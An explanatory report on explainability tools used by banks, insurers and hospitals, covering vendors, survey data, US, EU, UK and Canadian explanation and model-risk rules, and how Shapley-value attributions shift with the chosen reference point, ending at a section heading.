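# Commercial explainability tools in banking, insurance and hospitals

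## What explainability tools are and who uses them

Explainability tools are programs that explain the output of a statistical or machine-learning model in terms a person can follow. Banks use them to give reasons for a credit score, insurers to show what drove a premium, and hospitals to show why a program flagged a patient or a scan. Some firms buy the tool separately for a model they already run, while others get it bundled with the model.

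Demand for these tools grew as models became harder to interpret. For decades US lenders predicted default mostly with regressions, formulas that give each input a fixed weight. Developers picked a fairly small number of inputs by hand, and anyone with the formula could see how much each one mattered. Machine-learning algorithms find the predictive patterns themselves. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests new technology in finance, reports that the most complicated models draw on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and that an input's effect can change in size and even direction with the circumstances. This makes it hard to tell from the formula how much each input matters. Regulators and firms both worry about this. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for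 International Settlements, cites an industry survey in which explainability was the top AI issue that financial institutions raised with their supervisors.

### One refused application

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. The lender runs a model, meaning a procedure that takes in data about her and returns a number, in this case her estimated chance of default. Each input is a feature: the share of her existing credit limits that she is using (her credit utilisation), her late payments, the age of her oldest account, her income. The model returns 14%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses her. (The applicant and all her figures are invented.)

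A common kind of explainability tool produces an attribution, a set of numbers that divides the model's output among the features. The best-known family of methods for this is SHAP. Say the average applicant scores 6% and this one scores 14%, which is eight points worse. The tool splits the eight points among her features: five for utilisation, three for late payments, two for the short credit history, and minus two for her income, which counts in her favour. Somebody chose the average applicant as the reference point. If the tool instead compares her with people the bank only just approved, who score 10%, there are four points to split, and the features may come out in a different order, even though both sets of numbers can be correct.

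Three people have a use for an explanation of this refusal, and the raw attribution suits none of them especially well.

The applicant wants to know what went wrong and what she can do about it. US federal law entitles her to the "principal reasons" for the refusal, but "utilisation: +5" explains little to someone who has never seen the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that ordinary consumers may be better served by a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the inputs for the output to change. Their example is a mortgage that the bank would have approved had the customer's average debt been 15% lower. For the credit card applicant, paying her cards down from 90% of their limits to 60% might bring her under the cutoff. Some accurate reasons give her nothing to act on, though. Her short credit history counted two points against her, and she can only wait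 for it to lengthen.

The bank's validator is an employee who checks models and had no part in building this one. The work is part of model risk management, the governance, testing and independent review that a financial firm uses to control the harm its models can do. The validator is interested in this applicant mainly as an example of how the model behaves. They check whether higher utilisation raises the estimated risk across the whole range, or whether the pattern reverses somewhere for no good economic reason. They also check whether the model will stay reliable when unemployment rises, and whether a seemingly neutral feature lowers approvals for one racial group. Even accurate refusal letters can't answer these questions, because each letter covers one person under today's conditions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued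 in April with two other bank regulators and aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, replaced a framework dating from 2011. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other guidance withdrawn with that framework, including the 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models.

A supervisor works for a public authority outside the bank and needs evidence that the bank understands its models, knows where they fail, and has a named person who answers for them. Much of that evidence is in documents that record a model's assumptions, the validator's findings, and the limits on the model's use. Some banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, so a badly understood model can endanger the bank as well as the customer. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looked more closely at explainability where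 a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, staff, auditors or FINMA itself. It checked what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

It is unclear whether supervisors have the staff for this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators must train people to evaluate AI models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 48% of 130 authorities were still exploring AI for their own use or had not engaged with it. This is only indirect evidence that supervisors lack the staff, because an authority can examine a bank's model without using AI itself.

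Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most existing requirements don't distinguish between explanations for senior management, consumers and regulators. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors asks for this distinction, reasoning that auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders. Where rules don't require it, a firm can buy one tool and give everyone the same kind of output, even though it may not suit them all.

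### Two ways to get an explanation

The applicant needs an explanation of one output, which the field calls a local explanation. The validator needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all the cases it handles. Supervisors mostly want global explanations too. In practice, validators often investigate single unusual cases as well.

A firm can get either kind by using an interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that its own structure shows how it reaches an output. In a small decision tree, the explanation is the path a case takes through the branches ("utilisation above 80%? any late payment this year?"). A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a reader can see from the utilisation curve how utilisation affects the output. These models can become hard to interpret as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and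 colleagues cite research on mental load which found that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A tree with four hundred branches is therefore very hard to interpret in practice.

The alternative is to allow a model of any complexity and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model has run. SHAP, LIME and the usual methods for finding counterfactuals all work this way. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. FinRegLab found lenders using both approaches, and sometimes combining them by first limiting a model's complexity and then explaining what remained.

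A post hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong about how the model behaves. An explanation is faithful if it describes that behavior correctly. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. "Too much debt" sounds like a sensible reason for refusing credit whether or not debt affected the applicant's score. Interpretable models largely avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose the reference point and decide which few of forty features to include in the letter.

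The literature doesn't use "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for the extent to which a person can be given reasons for a model's output, and "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can understand its inner workings. The US standards body NIST reverses this, using "explainability" for how a model works and "interpretability" for why it produced an output. Many academics treat the words as synonyms. Both properties are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

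### Who sells them

Most of the mathematics behind these tools is public. Open-source code for the main methods is free to download, and FinRegLab describes vendors building known techniques into proprietary platforms for developing and monitoring models. A bank that buys such a platform is presumably paying in large part for connections to its data, records that an examiner can inspect, and technical support.

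Several largely unrelated kinds of company sell explainability tools. Credit-scoring firms such as FICO sell scores together with reason codes, standard phrases that each give an applicant one principal reason for a decision. Model-monitoring platforms track models that others built. There has been consolidation among these platforms, including the data company Snowflake's purchase of TruEra, one of the better-known ones, in 2024. Cloud providers offer explanation alongside storage and computing. Amazon, for example, launched SageMaker Clarify, which calculates SHAP values, in 2020. Insurance pricing software, such as that of the French company Akur8, tends to use interpretable models, whose curves an actuary can inspect and adjust.

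Hospitals get explanations as part of products they bought for other purposes. A maker of medical devices may add a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the model. The Korean company Lunit has done this with its software for reading chest X-rays. Suppliers of electronic health records build risk scores into the patient's chart. Epic, a large American supplier, has shown clinicians which measurements contributed to its score for patients who may be getting worse.

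Incitti's *Show me the money (and the explanation)* cites a British government estimate that 524 firms in the UK do some kind of AI assurance, along with a count of 84 specialists, up from 17 in 2023. Assurance also includes auditing, testing and certification, so the number of firms selling explanations must be much smaller.

An explanation can be harder to check when its seller also sells the model. A bank that built its own model can inspect it and test a vendor's explanation against it. A bank that licensed the model may be unable to, because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, providers can be reluctant to reveal how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. Authorities differ on what banks should do in that case. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. Japan's regulator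 accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. It says a firm must not treat a third party's model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it, which, applied literally, would rule out a lot of current software.

### How many firms use them

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of the 118 responding firms used AI. Of those users, 81% employed at least one explainability method, or roughly six in ten of all respondents. The most popular method was feature importance, a general ranking of which features matter most to a model, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

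Both leading methods produce numbers that are useful to technical readers but mostly not to applicants. The survey counted firms, not models, so a bank that explains one of its fifty models counts the same as a bank that explains all of them.

Many firms that used explainability tools did not report fully understanding their AI systems. Among firms that used AI or planned to, only 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI technologies they had in operation, while 46% reported a partial one, largely because of models bought from outside. About 72 respondents used an explainability method, and about 34 reported complete understanding. Even if all 34 used such a method, more than 30 other firms used one but did not report complete understanding.

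The Bank of England and the FCA published the successor survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms took part, that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, and that 86% of respondents used AI. The regulators warned against close comparison with 2024 because both the respondents and the scope had changed. Still, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35%, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on buying more of them. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had policies in place. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

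The type of AI in use has also changed. In 2024 the most common was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of uses. It typically works on a table of named features, and an attribution divides the model's output among those features. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text and other content, made up 56% of reported systems. A paragraph of generated text has no named feature such as "credit utilisation" to assign points to, so the popularity of SHAP in 2024 is weak evidence that firms can explain the systems they run now.

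A buyer or regulator can ask what any of these products outputs, what the rule requires, and whether the output accurately describes the model. For the refused applicant, the tool outputs four numbers and the law requires the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can turn those numbers into a letter that looks compliant without anyone having checked whether late payments affected her score.

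## What the law requires lenders to explain

A lender that uses a model must give refused applicants reasons, and if it is a bank, its supervisor also expects it to understand the model. The same software often serves both purposes, but a lender can do well at one and badly at the other. A bank might know exactly how its model treats every level of credit utilisation and still give a credit card applicant the wrong reason for a refusal. A small online lender might give accurate reasons without noticing that its model stops working when unemployment rises.

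### Reasons for the applicant in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and, since 1976, has required lenders to give reasons when they turn people down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), giving reasons is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain their decisions, and to help rejected applicants improve their credit or point out mistakes.

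Lenders give the reasons for a decision in an adverse action notice. A lender must provide one when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or declines to raise a credit limit. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. In the notice, the lender can either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

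The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, explains what counts as a reason. The lender must give specific principal reasons, so it can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. There is no fixed number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help, and lenders usually give four at most. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, and the CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

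The lender does not have to disclose its decision rule or explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. For the credit card applicant, "credit utilisation, late payments, length of credit history" would probably be enough. ECOA does not require the lender to disclose the 14% estimate, the 10% cutoff or the points for each feature. The applicant could use the listed reasons to spot an error (if she has never paid late, for example), but not to work out how far she would have to pay down her cards to be approved.

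Many lenders combine a model with other checks, and the reasons they give for refusing an applicant must come from the check that led to the refusal. If the lender refuses her because of the model's score, the reasons must come from the features the model scored. If she passes the model and a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model used some of the same facts. If the lender refuses her under an automatic bar, such as one for a past bankruptcy, it must name that bar. An attribution can therefore describe the model accurately but give the wrong reasons for a refusal that was based on another check.

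The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a notice when a decision is based at least partly on a consumer report, the file a credit bureau keeps on a person. This requirement applies to insurers, landlords and employers as well as lenders. Lenders often send both notices in one letter. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA notice is meant to alert people to negative information, and that they then have 60 days to ask for details.

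If the firm used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the range of possible scores, according to a Federal Reserve summary of the statute. It must include up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. Under the statute's definition, these factors are listed in order of their effect on the score. Regulation B's commentary has no rule about order.

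The key factors behind a credit score don't count as reasons for a refusal under ECOA. A lender's model may use the bureau's score as one of forty features, and what lowered that score may have little to do with the refusal. An applicant can therefore receive a letter with two correct lists that don't match, one giving the reasons for the refusal and the other the key factors behind the score.

### The circulars on complex algorithms

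The CFPB explained how these rules apply to machine learning in two circulars, which tell enforcement agencies how it reads the law. In the 2022 circular, it said that a lender must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm is. If the algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately, the lender may not use it, and can't claim as a defence that it didn't understand its own model.

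The CFPB went further in an endnote, writing that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that validation might be impossible for less interpretable models. This is about as close as American credit regulators have come to requiring evidence that explanations are faithful to the model.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. Lenders may not pick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the real one, and they may not give vague reasons. If a model turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too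 vague, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop. The CFPB had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines using data on customers' visits to pawn shops and night clubs, among other things.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, counted 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day (NCLC, 2025). Withdrawing the two circulars in such a large batch is weak evidence that the agency had come to think they were wrong.

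Lenders' formal duties hardly changed. The CFPB had described its circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The requirements it relied on, that reasons be specific, principal and accurate, come from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, which all remain in force and have no exception for complex models.

The endnote on post hoc explanations is the biggest loss, because the commentary on notices doesn't cover validating an explanation method. A lawyer could still argue that a lender can't know its reasons are accurate if it has never checked the tool that produced them, and NCLC advises consumer lawyers on using withdrawn guidance in court. But a judge can reject that argument, and no federal agency now tells lenders in advance that it agrees with it.

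### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

A bigger change came with the amended Regulation B. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. Until then, the regulation had recognised disparate impact, which meant that a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group, such as people of one race, more than others, even if the lender didn't intend this. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

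Under the CFPB's new rule, ECOA does not cover disparate impact claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that neutral-looking criteria now violate the regulation only when they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis.

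The CFPB's changes to Regulation B kept the lender's duty to send reasons. Even NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which is hostile to the changes, lists adverse action notices among the provisions that the CFPB left alone.

Before the change, Regulation B gave lenders a reason to use explainability tools to check whether a neutral-looking feature, such as a short credit history, was keeping out one group. A letter to a single applicant can't show this. Other laws still give lenders a reason to check. NCLC notes that disparate impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and Greenberg Traurig warns lenders that courts and state agencies have read New York and Illinois law to allow such claims for credit generally.

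The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged it in federal court in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed another suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC helps represent the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so it interprets the rule as an opponent. Greenberg Traurig, which advises lenders, is also unsure the rule will last, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

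### European law

In the European Union, a rejected loan applicant's right to an explanation comes mostly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 15 entitles a person who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has settled much of what these articles mean for credit in two judgments.

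The *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a person who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the features and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bureau would owe no explanation for a loan it hadn't refused, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The same problem can arise when a lender buys its model from a vendor.

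The Court settled what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case.

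This kind of explanation gives the applicant more information than an American notice must, because it covers how the company used her data. But the right to it applies only when a decision is automated or relies heavily on an automated score, and the person has to ask. An American lender must give its notice whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, partly closes this gap. If a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing.

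The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. Three articles deal with explanation, each for a different reader:

- Article 13 protects the deployer, here the lender using the system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Where applicable, these also describe any capability the system has to help explain its output.
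- Article 14 concerns the staff who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the habit of trusting it too much, and override it.
- Article 86 gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Lenders don't yet have to comply with most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because the postponed chapter defines those systems, Article 86 probably has little effect before December 2027. An applicant refused this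 winter has to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Understanding one's own model

For fifteen years, SR 11-7 was the main American text on a bank's duty to understand its models. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Under SR 11-7, a bank had to be able to show that a model was conceptually sound, meaning that its data, assumptions and method suited its purpose and that evidence supported those choices. A credit model might, for example, rate applicants as less risky once they have more than six late payments. That pattern might be real, or the model might have learned it from a handful of odd cases. A global explanation can reveal the pattern, but someone then has to decide whether it makes sense.

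That is the validator's job. According to Orrick, the 2011 text detailed how to keep validators independent, covering separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. If developers can safely ignore a validator who spots the late-payment pattern, even good analysis does not meet that standard.

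SR 26-2, which replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, keeps these ideas but drops most of the detail. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators still want effective challenge from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes. But they now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank may also use a model before validating it, for example when the business need is urgent, if it gives closer attention to the model's limits in the meantime.

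The regulators acknowledge that studying a model's theoretical construction to assess its conceptual soundness won't always be practical. They suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives. Explainability tools therefore have a recognised but optional place in American validation. The passage contains no guidance on telling a good measure from a bad one.

The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as a list of hand-written cutoffs. An ordinary regression presumably still counts, though a bank could argue that it isn't "complex". The regulators left generative AI out altogether.

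Banks below the $30 billion mark in SR 26-2 may also find the guidance relevant if they have many complex models. Orrick puts the old threshold at $1 billion, while the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) finds no monetary threshold in the text of SR 11-7. They can both be right, because the $1 billion figure dates from 2017, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third bank regulator, adopted SR 11-7.

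The most important change is probably one sentence on enforcement: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves regulators' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. The 2011 text was also only guidance, but the law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law.

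It is too early to know how banks will use this freedom. They still have a financial reason to validate their models, since bad models lose money, but banks that did it mainly to satisfy examiners now have less reason to continue. Orrick suggests that banks review policies they built around the old expectations, including fixed validation cycles and structural independence. More guidance may come, as the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), mentions a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

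None of this changes the legal duty to send reasons, which applies to lenders of every size. A bank with $5 billion in assets is mostly outside SR 26-2, but the reasons in its letters must still be accurate. If it doesn't validate its model, it is hard to see how it would know whether they are. The 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, now withdrawn, had an appendix that dealt with safety and compliance issues together.

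### The United Kingdom and Canada

The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes international approaches to model risk as increasingly divergent, and explainability is a good example. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in 2023 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA counts a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity. Complexity affects the model's risk rating, and riskier models get more frequent and intensive checks. The PRA also expects firms to ensure that a model's users know its merits and limits.

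Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), comes closer to making explainability a goal in its own right. Of the documents Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, only the 2023 draft of OSFI's guideline E-23 explicitly stated that validators were expected to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks.

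The three countries would treat a hard-to-explain credit model differently. An American bank may use interpretability measures as evidence if it finds them practical. A British bank has to count the lack of explainability towards the model's risk. Under the wording of Canada's 2023 draft, a validator would have to ask whether the people who rely on the model can understand it.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

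Few supervisors are as direct about explainability as OSFI. The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, published by the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, covers six documents from five countries. Its main legal finding is that most guidance on model risk implies explainability without naming it. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's theory and logic, validators must judge whether it is sound, and under SR 11-7 business staff had to be able to question outputs that made no sense. A bank would struggle to meet any of these requirements with a model that none of its staff can explain.

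One of the exceptions was the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, in which the OCC explicitly mentioned explainability and asked examiners to judge whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. The OCC rescinded the handbook in April 2026 along with the rest of the old framework.

Leaving the requirement implicit means that banks face the strongest demands for explanation where they are least able to meet them. Supervisors ask for the most scrutiny of the riskiest models, and a model that is hard to explain will often get a high risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a strict reading of the guidelines could rule out deep neural networks, because nobody can conclusively trace such a model's output back to combinations of its inputs.

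They propose that supervisors admit that explainability may conflict with performance, and let banks trade some of one for the other. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by testing the two against each other in varied scenarios. If the complex model fell somewhat short of the supervisor's standard for explainability but performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could still allow it.

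In return, the bank would accept safeguards. These could include frequent tests of whether the outputs stay stable, some of them run by outsiders, along with continuous monitoring, tighter control of data and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to switch the model off quickly in uses that could seriously hurt customers or the bank itself.

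Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or tightening the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own calculations can reduce its required capital.

The proposal works only if a bank can prove that a model performs well without being able to explain it. Lenders can partly do this, because they can count how many borrowers repay. But loans take months or years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records also cover only past economic conditions. A pattern that the model picked up by accident may do no harm until unemployment rises. Catching such patterns early is one of the main reasons validators want explanations, though stability tests would find some of them.

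There may also be fewer hard choices than the proposal assumes. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, argue in a report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. Requiring banks to first justify using a complex model would show how often complex models do predict better.

A supervisor's waiver would affect only a bank's duty to understand its model. An American bank would still have to give the credit card applicant accurate reasons, and a European bank would still have to give its customers the explanations that EU law requires. Several of these rules require accuracy or clarity in general terms, but none sets a measure of faithfulness, a minimum score or a procedure for comparing an explanation with the model.

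| Duty | Reader | Required content | Test of accuracy for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | Refused applicant, or customer whose terms worsen | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four; no need to say how or why they counted | Reasons must accurately describe the factors scored; no set way to check |
| FCRA (US) | Person whose credit score the firm used | Score, range, and up to four key factors (five if inquiries are one) | Factors must be in order of their effect on the score; no set way to check |
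| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | None set; an authority or court can examine disputed material |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Consumer whose assessment involved automated processing | Clear explanation of the assessment and of the processing's logic and risks | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU, from December 2027) | Lender using the system | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and interpretation of output | None; the accuracy figures describe the system |
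| AI Act, Article 14 (EU, from December 2027) | Staff who oversee the system | Means to understand, interpret and override it | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU, little effect before December 2027) | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| SR 26-2 (US, not enforceable) | Validators, managers, examiners | Evidence of conceptual soundness, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring | None; the tests concern the model |
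| PRA principles (UK) | Validators, managers, model users, supervisor | Risk rating that reflects explainability; the model's merits and limits | None |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Validators and other stakeholders | In the 2023 draft, validation that the model is understandable to them | None |

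## How the tools compute an explanation

None of these rules specifies how a lender should calculate the reasons it gives. The lender or its vendor picks a method, and different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Most methods are post hoc and measure how a model's output changes when its inputs change.

### Shapley values

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. The employees arrive one at a time, and each employee's share is the amount by which profit rises when she arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. To explain a model, SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's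 output as the profit.

The share of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *d* features, and *S* is a group of features that arrive before *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are absent. The difference in square brackets is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*.

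The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the output at the reference point. This property, called additivity, lets a tool split the credit card applicant's eight points among her features with nothing left over. Shapley proved that only one rule has this property and three others: features that contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

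The shares add up whichever reference point the lender picks, so a correct total is no evidence that the lender picked a sensible one.

### One applicant with two leading reasons

A small invented model shows how much the reference point matters. It has two features, *U* for high utilisation and *D* for a past late payment, each either 0 or 1. The risk of default, in percent, is 2 + 6*U* + 4*D* + 8*UD*. The last term is an interaction that adds eight percentage points only for people with both problems.

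| Applicant | *U* | *D* | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Late payment only | 0 | 1 | 6% |
| High utilisation only | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| Both problems | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Suppose an applicant has both high credit utilisation and a late payment, and the lender compares her with someone who has neither. Together they raise the risk from 2 to 20, a difference of 18 points. If utilisation is added first, it raises the risk by 6 points and the late payment then adds 12. If the late payment is added first, it adds 4 points and utilisation then adds 14. Averaging the two orders attributes 10 points to utilisation and 8 to the late payment, so utilisation is the main reason.

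The lender could instead compare her with someone who has high utilisation but has never paid late. That person scores 8, so there are 12 points to explain. They have the same utilisation, so it gets no points and the late payment gets all 12. The leading reason has changed, although the model and the applicant are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, makes the same point with an even simpler model and concludes that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

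Many lenders would compare the applicant with a group of people and average the results. If nobody in the group has paid late, her late payment is the leading reason unless more than about 86% of the group have low utilisation. A lender could therefore change the leading reason by changing who is in the group.

The same thing happens in more realistic data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses simulated credit bureau records to examine a declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. Delinquency was the leading factor when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but her use of revolving credit came first when she was compared with narrow passers who had more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%. US law doesn't settle which comparison is right.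 Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official commentary on Regulation B describes comparisons with people at or just above the passing score and comparisons with all applicants.

Even the way a developer codes the data can change the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference point is zero for every feature. Being male gets a share of zero when male is coded as 0 and minus ten when it is coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

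### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models need a value for every feature, so to leave income out, a tool has to fill in a substitute value. With a single reference person, it uses that person's income. With a group, it has two main options, which give the same results if the features are independent but different results if they are correlated.

The marginal version fills in values from randomly chosen people, whatever the applicant's other features are. This can create impossible records. A tool might keep an applicant's balance and credit limit but use someone else's utilisation, even though utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The model then scores a record unlike anything in its training data. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by replacing the three features together as one block.

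The conditional version fills in missing values from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are present. The combinations are realistic, but a feature can get a share of the credit because it is correlated with something the model uses. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave it high importance, because it was correlated with features such as arm circumference and blood pressure. The conditional version is also harder to calculate, because few people match an applicant on several features at once.

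Researchers disagree about which version is better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data. For adverse action notices, the marginal version seems safer. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a conditional attribution could list income as the top reason when the model never used it. A validator worried that a model relies on race through correlated features may want the conditional version, because it can attribute influence to race even if race isn't an input the model uses.

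### How SHAP makes the calculation affordable

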